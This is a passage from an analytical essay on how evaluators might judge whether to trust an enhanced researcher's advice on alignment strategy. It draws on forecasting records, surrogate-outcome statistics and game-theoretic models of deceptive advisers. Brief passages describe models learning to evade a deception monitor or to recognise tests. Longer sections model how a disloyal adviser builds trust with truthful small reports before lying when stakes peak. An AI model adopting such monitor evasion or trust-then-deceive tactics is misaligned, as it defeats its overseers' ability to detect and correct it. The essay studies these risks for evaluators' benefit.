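Before these results came in, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had taken Tetlock's shorter-range findings as a sign that long-term political forecasting was impossible. The nuclear forecasts suggest that this was too sweeping. Their account of where expertise comes from is still useful, partly because they began as opponents. Over their careers, Kahneman had documented errors of intuition while Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked.

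They agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular, with cues that reliably go with what happens next. The person also needs enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests were positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Research taste could be a skill of this kind even when the researcher can't put it into words.

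Choosing an alignment strategy meets neither condition well. Nobody has yet carried a strategy through to a superintelligent system, so nobody knows which early signs predict success. Feedback takes years and is ambiguous when it comes, as the two verdicts on mechanistic interpretability show. Running experiments on today's models is much more like the nurses' work, because a researcher can try something and see within days that it failed.

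The same person can therefore have good intuitions about experiments and poor ones about strategy. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. For example, auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman particularly worried that professionals gain confidence from plentiful feedback on short-term tasks, then carry it into long-term judgments where feedback is scarce. A good record on short questions could make a researcher more confident about strategy without improving their judgment of it.

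Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease he was predicting. An alignment researcher could make a similar mistake by training a model whenever a monitor catches it deceiving someone. If the model learns to avoid the monitor, the monitor catches less deception and the researcher becomes more confident in the method.

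But these conditions apply to intuition, and the nuclear experts could not have learned 25-year forecasting by practice, since nobody gets to make many such forecasts and see the results. They seem to have relied on knowledge of how and why countries build bombs. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea held its first test nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues think the answers to a few questions might reproduce most of the experts' forecasts, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and whether it felt its existence was under threat.

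Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers could understand their subject deeply enough to work without much feedback, as Einstein understood gravity. Kahneman and Klein's argument doesn't rule this out, but it gives an evaluator reason to trust a strategic hunch that the researcher can't explain less than a strategic view derived from a theory, especially if the theory also makes predictions that somebody can check sooner.

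### When an early result can replace a late one

An evaluator can also look at the plan instead of the person, and ask whether its early results are a good enough guide to its later ones. Medical researchers face this question when they want to approve a drug on the basis of, say, tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for such a proxy outcome. Let *T* be the choice between two plans, *S* the early result and *Y* the later outcome that matters. Then *S* can stand in for *Y* if

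P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

In words, once the evaluator knows the early result, knowing which plan produced it gives no further information about the later outcome.

Suppose two teams use different methods to search for a faster sorting algorithm, and the outcome that matters is the computing time saved worldwide over the next ten years. The early result is each algorithm's measured speed and memory use. Two algorithms that are equal on these measures should save the same amount of time, regardless of which method found them, so the condition roughly holds.

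Suppose that two training methods each reduce deception to 1% of today's test cases, but one makes the model more honest and the other teaches it to recognise tests. The outcome of interest is how a much more capable model will behave when it could get away with deceiving people. Knowing which method a team used would greatly help to predict that behaviour, even though the test results are identical, so the condition fails. The method that teaches models to recognise tests could even score better on the tests and lead to worse behaviour later, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

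*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways the condition can fail. Part of the plan's effect may bypass the early result, as in the deception example, or a hidden factor may affect both the early and late outcomes. For example, a rich laboratory may produce more early papers and more late successes, so early papers would appear to predict success even if writing more of them did not contribute to it.

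Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early results into a single prediction, the surrogate index. Analysts use older cases, in which both the early and late results are known, to estimate

*μ*(*s*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*],

the average late outcome among cases whose early results were *s*. They then apply this formula to a new experiment whose late outcome is still unknown. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the method. Besides Prentice's condition and a fair comparison between the groups in the new experiment, the relationship between early and late results has to be the same in the new cases as in the old ones. Alignment has no old cases of this kind, because nobody has seen the late outcome even once. An evaluator would have to borrow the relationship from some other technology and assume that it applied.

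Online platforms are in a much better position, and their experience is fairly encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, most of them too short to measure what the companies care about. The experts agreed that the long-run effect of a change usually has the same sign as the short-run effect. Netflix would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

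Most of the exceptions are in a few areas, including changes to the quality of content. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that promote quality, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures than other users, but after two years they were less active. Someone judging by the first month would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rules.

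Choosing the right proxy can matter too. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of deciding which customers a company should target. After the first month, a surrogate index estimated effects on revenue that were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. A policy based directly on the first few months' revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. The researchers could confirm this only after the 18 months had passed. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces well-run long experiments for finding or checking good proxies, and few platforms have enough of them. They also warn that simple proxies may do badly on new products and radical changes, a description that fits superintelligence.

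Prentice's condition, applied to researchers, requires that two people with equal scores on short questions be equally likely to be right on long ones. This is unlikely to hold, since people can earn the same score in different ways. Some of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, for example, did well partly by updating often. An evaluator interested in long questions should therefore score people's first forecasts and ignore their updates.

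### Whether skill transfers between fields

If alignment strategy offers no feedback, an evaluator might test the researcher in fields that do. Alignment strategy looks like one of Nguyen's cognitive islands, where only experts can identify experts. But Nguyen doesn't think non-experts are always helpless there. In one of his examples, someone knows he tends to miss racial insensitivity, so he defers to a friend whose judgment has seemed good on other moral questions. By the same reasoning, an enhanced researcher who does brilliantly in every field outsiders can test probably deserves some trust in a field they can't test.

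Nguyen points out that his example works only if the different parts of morality are not isolated from one another. The link is also weaker in the researcher's case than between nuclear engineering and particle physics. Nuclear engineers use particle physics, but a researcher who predicts the results of chemistry experiments isn't using their alignment strategy to do so, so a correct prediction supports the strategy only as evidence of the researcher's general ability.

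Tests in many fields would give better evidence of general ability than a long record in one. Suppose an enhanced researcher beats the specialists in ten fields out of ten. The reasoning that gave a 1 in 32 chance of failure after thirty successes also gives an 11 in 12 chance of beating the specialists in an eleventh field, if that field is drawn at random from the same set. Alignment strategy is not a random draw, because it lacks the quick feedback that made the other ten testable. The evaluator can reduce this difference by choosing fields where feedback is slow, but must then wait longer for results.

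Expertise improved forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of border disputes, even though both belong to international politics. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this may be because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics of changing a border. If so, whether the test field is as poorly understood as alignment matters more than whether its subject matter is similar.

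People would also disagree about which fields to use. Nguyen argues that a cognitive island cannot have an uncontroversial credential, since people with different views will recognise different experts. A record of predicting machine learning experiments would impress someone who thinks alignment is mainly an engineering problem, but someone who thinks it is mainly conceptual might consider that record irrelevant and ask about mathematics or philosophy. They could both accept every score and still disagree about whether to trust the researcher.

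### How fast taste goes stale

A record also describes the past. Researchers develop their taste largely by learning what has worked, from their own experience or from what they read and hear from others. As a field moves, its problems look less like the ones that formed that taste. Complexity theorists who spent decades learning which problems were out of reach may have found some of that knowledge out of date after October 2026.

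This limits how much a slow record can ever be worth. Suppose that an outcome loses half its value as evidence every *h* years, and that *n* outcomes arrive each year. However long the evaluator waits, the whole record is never worth more than about

*n* × *h* / ln 2

fresh outcomes. With three outcomes a year and a half-life of five years, the limit is about 22. Telling a researcher who is right 70% of the time from a coin-flipper, with odds of 20 to 1, takes about 36. The evaluator would never get there, because the old evidence would go stale as fast as the new evidence arrived. At thirty outcomes a year, the limit would be about 216.

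The five-year half-life is invented, and some evidence suggests that judgment lasts longer. Among the physicists Sinatra and colleagues studied, the multiplier *Q* was fairly stable over whole careers. But those physicists kept working and could renew their taste as physics changed, and *Q* measures much besides taste. An enhanced researcher might renew their taste much faster than other people, and might need to, because their own discoveries would change the field and make their earlier successes a poorer guide to what to do next.

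An evaluator could measure, without a long wait, how quickly an enhanced researcher acquires taste and how quickly taste goes stale. For the first, the evaluator could move the researcher into an unfamiliar field and count the months until their forecasts of unpublished results match the specialists'. For the second, the evaluator could ask specialists who left the field one, five and ten years ago to forecast the same results. People who leave a field may have been worse at it to begin with, so it would help to have some forecasts they made before leaving.

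## Scored forecasts about AI and its risks

An evaluator who wants a test closer to alignment strategy can look at forecasts about AI itself. People already use such forecasts to argue about whose views on AI risk deserve trust. Several of the records include forecasts about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

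### A bet between two alignment researchers

Yudkowsky expects a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from modest abilities to overwhelming ones, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks gradual progress is more likely. In late 2021 they looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and Christiano published the result in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance of an AI winning gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

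Christiano also wrote down in advance how much credit each result would earn. If the figures are exactly 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, a gold medal would double the odds on Yudkowsky's judgment relative to Christiano's, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky earned the full bit nearly three and a half years later.

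That is very little evidence. Even if 16% were exactly right for a whole series of such bets, it would take about 87 of them to reach odds of 20 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. One commenter thought a factor of two was far too large an update and suggested 1.05, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of thinking on each side, but an evaluator would want to compare the two men's underlying theories of AI.

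Yudkowsky did well only compared with Christiano. Another commenter gave 30%, based only on an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought, and outscored Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky outscored Christiano. A play-money prediction market stood at 58% until one trader bet it down to 40%. Few people would conclude from these forecasts that the commenter or the traders should direct alignment strategy.

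The terms also left some room for dispute. On the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that the largest point of confusion was whether the deadline was the end of 2025 or that summer's Olympiad. He later confirmed that the answer to the market's question was yes, but the two men might have disagreed about who won if an AI had first reached gold level in November.

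The result is even weaker evidence on the questions an evaluator would want their advice about. Christiano warned beforehand that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that he and Yudkowsky were both optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. He did expect a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from about 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, but those are beliefs about how fast AI will advance. An AI is about as likely to solve Olympiad problems whether or not anyone can align a superintelligence, so the likelihood ratio on the alignment question is close to 1.

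Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for better questions. Yudkowsky named several things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended. When the Olympiad market settled, one reader remarked on having lost track of which models of AI had led to the disagreement.

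### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A few months after the bet, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and the others were experts on the risks. They answered 172 questions, some due within three years and others about dangers up to 2100. The tournament had four stages, and the organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

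By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters did about as well overall as experts answering questions in their own fields, but the experts did better on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. The first three rows cover standard language model tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

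| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad was close to Christiano's, and Yudkowsky's was about seven times the superforecasters'. These comparisons are rough because the forecasts were made at different times and had slightly different terms.

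Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent. But all four depended on how quickly AI was improving. If they count as a single outcome, the ratio is about 3.

The experts may also have been right about AI because of a tendency to expect a lot from the technology they work on, which would not help elsewhere. Climate experts expected more from green technology than the superforecasters did, and were further off. They predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

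The organisers also checked whether people who did better on short-run questions held different views of the long run. Correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A sample of 169 people would very probably have revealed a correlation of 0.3, although luck in the 38 outcomes makes any real connection look weaker than it is. An evaluator could not settle the argument about AI risk by listening to the most accurate forecasters, because they did not tend towards higher or lower estimates than the others.

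This does not show whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run accuracy. The most accurate short-run forecasters might still be the best judges of long-run risk, even if they disagree with one another about it. It is also unclear how much skill the scores measured. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who expected little to change would have done well on those questions and badly on the AI ones, but a single accuracy score combines the two.

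An evaluator might reasonably give the AI questions more weight when the subject is AI risk. According to Longterm Wiki, the experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Structured debate hardly narrowed the gap. Someone who trusted the groups equally in 2022 would have averaged these to about 1.7%. Weighting the experts 3 to 1 raises the average to 2.3%, and weighting them 65 to 1 raises it to just under 3%. This reweighting assumes that people who predict test scores well are equally good at predicting extinction. It also can't reveal an error if both groups are wrong in the same direction.

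The next large set of forecasting questions is due to resolve in 2030. The results will show whether people who forecast well three years ahead also forecast well eight years ahead, and whether those who succeed at both have distinctive views about extinction.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Newer forecasts show the same pattern with larger errors. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and that strong record did not transfer to these forecasts.

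The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven with a million-dollar prize for each, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. As a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel on AI, he also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most panellists', but the score reached 94% by September.

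Todd writes that anyone who heard company heads say something would happen in six months, and expected it in six to 18 months, would have done fairly well. An evaluator can make the same kind of adjustment for a forecaster with a consistent bias. Todd's observation also complicates Goldman's advice to look at interests, since the people with the most money at stake made some of the better forecasts. But the comparison covers a period in which AI progress sped up, which makes anyone who habitually expects fast progress look like a good forecaster. The same habit would have led to poor forecasts about carbon capture.

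People can also correct themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. An evaluator looking for foresight should give more credit to those who held the higher expectations from the start.

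### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

Bets and tournaments cover only people who agree to take part. For anyone else, an evaluator has to reconstruct a record from old writing. Ben Garfinkel tried this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after Yudkowsky suggested in an essay that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's estimate out of respect for him, and argued that they should defer to him no more than to any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

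He thought two of his examples were fairly clear failures. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently believed that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel's other examples depend more on interpretation. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power having a few deep insights, writing the code in a basement and setting off an intelligence explosion. AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better, though Hanson had also praised a project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive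 despite their important gaps, had relied too heavily on a theorem about rational choice, and had never publicly taken account of his mixed record.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended the choice by saying that Yudkowsky was already widely respected and often drew attention to his own successes. In later reflections posted under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, formed an impression, and used the cases that came to mind first. He conceded that he should have said this in the original post and that he had not properly defended its main claim, and he said he might drop the example about rational choice.

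Garfinkel's examples of bad predictions provide little evidence that Yudkowsky is a poor forecaster, because we don't know how many claims Yudkowsky made. A critic who searches two decades of prolific writing will find five bad predictions whether the writer is a good forecaster or a poor one. The examples would be stronger evidence if Garfinkel had searched other people's writing in the same way, or if somebody had listed the claims before their outcomes were known.

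Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had been very young when he made the earliest claims, and one compared them to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that it is unusual to decide at that age that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, and then to found an organisation to deal with it. He also thought the prediction resembled Yudkowsky's present one too closely to ignore. A similar objection would be stronger for an enhanced researcher, whose claims from before the enhancement came from a less capable mind. An evaluator would have reason to discard those claims as evidence of skill, and the useful part of the record might be only a few years long.

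In the longest reply, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that most people with clean records have never made a large claim. Judging people by their misses would therefore reward those who say little or repeat the consensus. Yudkowsky saw the importance of AI risk long before most people, and Ngo considered the later shift of opinion toward Yudkowsky's view better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's list. But that shift consists of other people's opinions, which Yudkowsky's own writing partly shaped, and no outcome has yet confirmed them.

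Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had probably done a great deal of good by drawing attention to the problem, but denied that this made his probabilities more reliable. The first person to take a theory seriously may have more insight than everyone else, or may have become confident before the evidence justified it, and may also grow attached to the theory. Garfinkel pointed out that the first scientist to propose a new interpretation of quantum mechanics would not necessarily be the best judge of whether it is true.

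Ngo and another researcher, Rohin Shah, then argued about how much the exact probabilities matter. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and still giving weight to the corrected view. He argued that a funder mainly needs to know which ideas to take seriously, and that a factor of two in someone's confidence seldom changes a decision. Shah gave an example where the difference is far larger. If AI will kill everyone with 99.99% probability, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, then preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the probability is below 50%, pandemic prevention keeps more than half its value.

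Ngo responded by proposing a compromise between policies instead of an average of probabilities. He would work out which policy each coherent worldview supports, then look for a compromise that gives each worldview priority on the questions most important to it. Yudkowsky's view might then influence what new alignment researchers study without taking all the money from pandemic prevention. Shah replied that somebody still has to decide how large a share each view gets, and that raising a share from 10% to 20% is a big change. He added that a person's past beliefs are among the few things an evaluator can inspect when setting that share.

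They were partly talking about different abilities. A researcher may be excellent at noticing important ideas but poor at estimating how likely they are to be true. Garfinkel's examples, if representative, are evidence about the estimates. An evaluator could use such a researcher's list of neglected problems and get the probabilities from someone else.

### Grading a scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo made his forecasts as a scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, which described each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it in chronological order because real events run from past to future, and noted that most authors instead start from an ending and arrange the story to reach it (Kokotajlo, 2021).

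*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives an outsider's grades for the forecast's first three years. The grader found 35 statements that could count as predictions and gave each 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. The yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, which is 54% counting only full successes and 67% with half credit for partial ones. The annual State of AI Report, whose writers grade their own predictions, has a record of 48% and 57% by the same two measures.

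Kokotajlo's forecasts were less accurate for later years. Seven of his nine statements about 2022 were fully right, but only seven of 16 about 2024. He did well on technical details, such as the computing power used in the largest training runs, and less well on society, where he expected enthusiasm for AI to fade in 2024 and the chip shortage to ease.

The grades are rather rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on a later scenario. A reader noticed that the evidence cited for one of the most impressive successes was a model trained with less than a tenth of the predicted computing power, and suggested a better example. The grader also rated how difficult each prediction had been, but did this in 2025, when the answers were known and it was hard to remember how strange something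 had sounded in 2021. Isaac Asimov's predictions had scored lower on the same scale, but he was looking an average of 36 years ahead, so another well-informed person's scenario from 2021 would be a more useful comparison.

The later scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI taking over programmers' work early in 2027 and improving to superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so a delay of a year or two would not by itself make them bad forecasters.

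Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. This avoids calling a prediction wrong when it was merely early. They had expected the best AI score on a programming test to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rose to about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. They graded the verbal predictions with comments such as "fairly accurate" and judged most of them to be on pace.

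The overall figure depends on how they combined the numbers. They averaged within categories first and got about 65% of the predicted pace. Taking all 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they thought should not dominate. They deserve some credit for choosing the less flattering method. Other choices mattered just as much. For example, progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times the predicted pace when they compared it with a corrected forecast, but 0.66 times when they compared it with the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

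The grades have also changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in August. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's co-authors wrote that company valuations, which they had graded at 44% of the predicted pace a few months earlier, were now about on trend. A funder who had acted on the February grade for valuations would have relied on a number that soon changed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which graded another well-known AI forecast, left four of that forecast's eight main predictions open or marked them too early to judge. It also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes later regrading harder to bias.

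People who agree on a forecast's grade can still disagree about what comes next. Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland had worked together on the same data, but in the August update they gave different dates for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would happen by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

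*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race to build more powerful AI continues and a more hopeful one in which people slow down. Both endings start from roughly the same point, and the predictions for 2025 belong to the part they share. Even a perfect grade for that year would therefore not help show which ending is more likely.

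## What a good record says about a researcher's intentions

The scores discussed so far measure how often a forecaster was right. An evaluator who acts on an enhanced researcher's advice also needs the researcher to have the aims they profess, and accuracy is poor evidence of that. A loyal adviser gives accurate advice on small matters to help the evaluator, but a disloyal one may give the same advice to build trust they will need later. If both would behave identically, each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 between loyalty and disloyalty, so even thirty correct answers should not change the evaluator's estimate of the researcher's loyalty.

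Ettinger and Jehiel's *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2016) gives an example from the Second World War. German counter-intelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in Western Europe, and kept their transmitters running. The Germans sent Moscow accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would still believe a false message when it mattered most. Moscow could check the messages fairly quickly, but checking true messages could not reveal who was sending them. The plan went wrong because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, got a warning out.

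### A friend or an enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, worked out when a disloyal adviser should tell the truth and when he should use the trust he has earned to deceive. A listener repeatedly decides whether to believe an adviser, and some decisions matter more than others. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each decision, the listener finds out whether the report was true and revises the probability that the adviser is a friend. Friends always tell the truth in this model, so a single lie exposes an enemy. A true report is evidence of friendship only to the extent that an enemy would have lied.

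A two-round example illustrates this, using the payoffs from Ettinger and Jehiel's version of the game. In each round, a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and only the adviser knows which. The listener hears the adviser's report and acts on some probability that the statement is true. The listener's loss is the Brier score of that probability times the decision's importance, and an adviser who is an enemy gains the same amount. The listener is initially 80% sure that the adviser is a friend, and the second decision is five times as important as the first.

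In the second round, an enemy lies because there is no later round in which being trusted would help. The listener knows this and gives the report an 80% chance of being true. If the adviser is an enemy, the listener loses and the enemy gains 5 × 0.8², or 3.2. An enemy who lied in the first round would gain 1 from a listener who fully believed the report. But the listener would then ignore the second report and act as if the chances were 50%, so the enemy would gain only 5 × 0.5², or 1.25, in that round and 2.25 in total. The enemy therefore tells the truth first and lies second. Since a friend would also have told the truth in the first round, the listener is still exactly 80% sure that the adviser is a friend.

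If the second decision is only half as important as the first, the enemy gains too little by waiting and lies at once. At intermediate levels of importance, the enemy has to randomise between lying early and telling the truth, because if enemies always lied early, one true report would earn complete trust, and an enemy would do better to send one.

| Importance of second decision (first = 1) | Enemy's first report | Chance of a friend after a true first report |
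|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always false | 100% |
| 1 | False 83% of the time | 96% |
| 2 | False 23% of the time | 84% |
| 5 | Always true | 80% |

The same first-round test therefore reveals a lot about loyalty when little depends on the second round, and nothing when a great deal does. If *α* is the initial probability of a friend and *x* is the relative importance of the second decision, an enemy never lies early when

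*x*(*α*² − 1/4) ≥ 1.

A longer record helps only a little. With thirty small decisions before the big one, an enemy who starts with 80% trust will answer all thirty truthfully if the last decision is more than about 21 times as important as each of the others. The choice of plan to use on a superintelligence would easily exceed that.

Sceptical evaluators can learn more. If an evaluator starts with 30% trust in the researcher and every enemy tells the truth in the first round, trust will still be 30% in the second round and the evaluator will ignore the report, so an enemy might as well lie at once. Some enemies must therefore lie in the first round. A true first report then raises trust to a little over 50%, and the figure stays close to that however important the second decision is.

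Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give a five-round example with a similar result. A board can hire a dull but safe candidate or a more capable one, who it thinks has a one in three chance of sharing its aims. It would hire the safe candidate for a single term, but over five terms it hires the capable one, who follows the board's preferred policy for the first three terms whatever their real aims. The board's estimate stays at one in three during those terms, but it is still glad it made the hire because it gets better work than the safe candidate would have done. An enhanced researcher with hostile aims would likewise have to do years of useful work to earn trust, and the evaluator would keep the results.

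Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether people play this way. Their game had twenty rounds, and the fifth counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong. They had to lie in about half of the rounds but could choose which. About 27% of them told the truth four times and lied in the fifth round. These deceivers were about 22% of all senders, slightly more than the machines, so a receiver who had seen four true messages had a roughly even chance of being lied to next. Receivers trusted the fifth message too much, and the deceivers earned more than the other human senders.

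Ettinger and Jehiel think about three-quarters of the players reasoned coarsely. A coarse receiver assumes that human senders are equally likely to lie in any round. After four true messages, that receiver puts the chance that the sender is a machine at 80% and the chance of a lie at only 10%. An evaluator who treats every item in a track record as an equally good test of honesty makes the same mistake. When receivers knew the senders' motives, they learned to do better after playing a couple of times, but an evaluator may have only one chance to judge. The theory does not explain why only 5% of senders used the tactic when the game ended straight after the important round, since that change should have made no difference.

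The people in the experiment lied because the rules rewarded lying, so the results can't be used to estimate how many researchers are enemies. But the results suggest that the tactic works on people who have been told that some advisers lie.

### Lies that pass as mistakes

In Sobel's model the adviser knows the truth, so one false report exposes an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to advisers, such as company insiders and financial gurus, whose private information is sometimes wrong. Honest advisers then make false statements too, so a dishonest one can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

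Suppose an honest adviser is right 80% of the time, and a dishonest adviser with the same information reports the opposite of what they believe one time in ten. The dishonest adviser would still be right 74% of the time. By the method used earlier for separating skill from luck, an evaluator would need about 285 outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the adviser is dishonest, which would take 95 years at three outcomes a year.

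A dishonest adviser can do more damage with fewer lies by lying only on important questions. One who lies only on the three most important of thirty questions can expect to get about 22 right, against 24 for an honest adviser, and chance alone typically shifts a score by about two. The evaluator's best defence is to mark the important questions beforehand and score them separately. The dishonest adviser would get all three wrong 51% of the time, compared with less than 1% for an honest one. But the evaluator has to know which questions are important to the adviser, and the harm may be done before the answers arrive.

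An evaluator who has only an enhanced researcher's record cannot tell whether its errors are lies, even though honest errors would be rare. If the researcher knows the answer 99% of the time and lies one time in ten, they will be right on about 89% of questions, the same as an honest researcher whose skill is 89%. An evaluator who also knew about the 99% would notice the discrepancy after about 18 questions.

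The evaluator could use the bank of finished but unpublished results described earlier to measure the researcher's accuracy on questions in which they have no stake, then compare it with their accuracy on questions where they stand to gain. A large gap would be a warning sign, though it might also arise because questions about a researcher's own plans may be harder. A researcher who expected the comparison could also shrink the gap by deliberately giving worse answers on the neutral questions.

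### Honest people who want to look good

A researcher with no hostile aims can still give distorted advice. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped Sobel's assumption that friends always tell the truth. In the model, a loyal adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects that the adviser might be biased towards one policy. Recommending that policy lowers the adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be right, because a biased adviser would have recommended it anyway. A loyal adviser who expects to have useful advice to give later may therefore hide the truth now. If future influence matters enough compared with the current decision, the decision maker learns nothing from the current advice.

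Enhanced researchers would often be in this position. Suppose one of them honestly concludes that only enhanced people should have access to a dangerous result. An evaluator worried about a power grab would hear the same recommendation that someone seeking power would make. The researcher might recommend open access instead to keep the evaluator's trust, even though that could be the wrong policy.

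Competence raises a similar problem. An earlier draft by Morris (1997) describes a capable scientist who sees something surprising in the laboratory. Poor scientists report surprising things more often, so the capable one may hold the finding back until conservative results have established their reputation. This incentive suppresses insights that specialists would find surprising, which are the main reason the evaluator wants an enhanced researcher.

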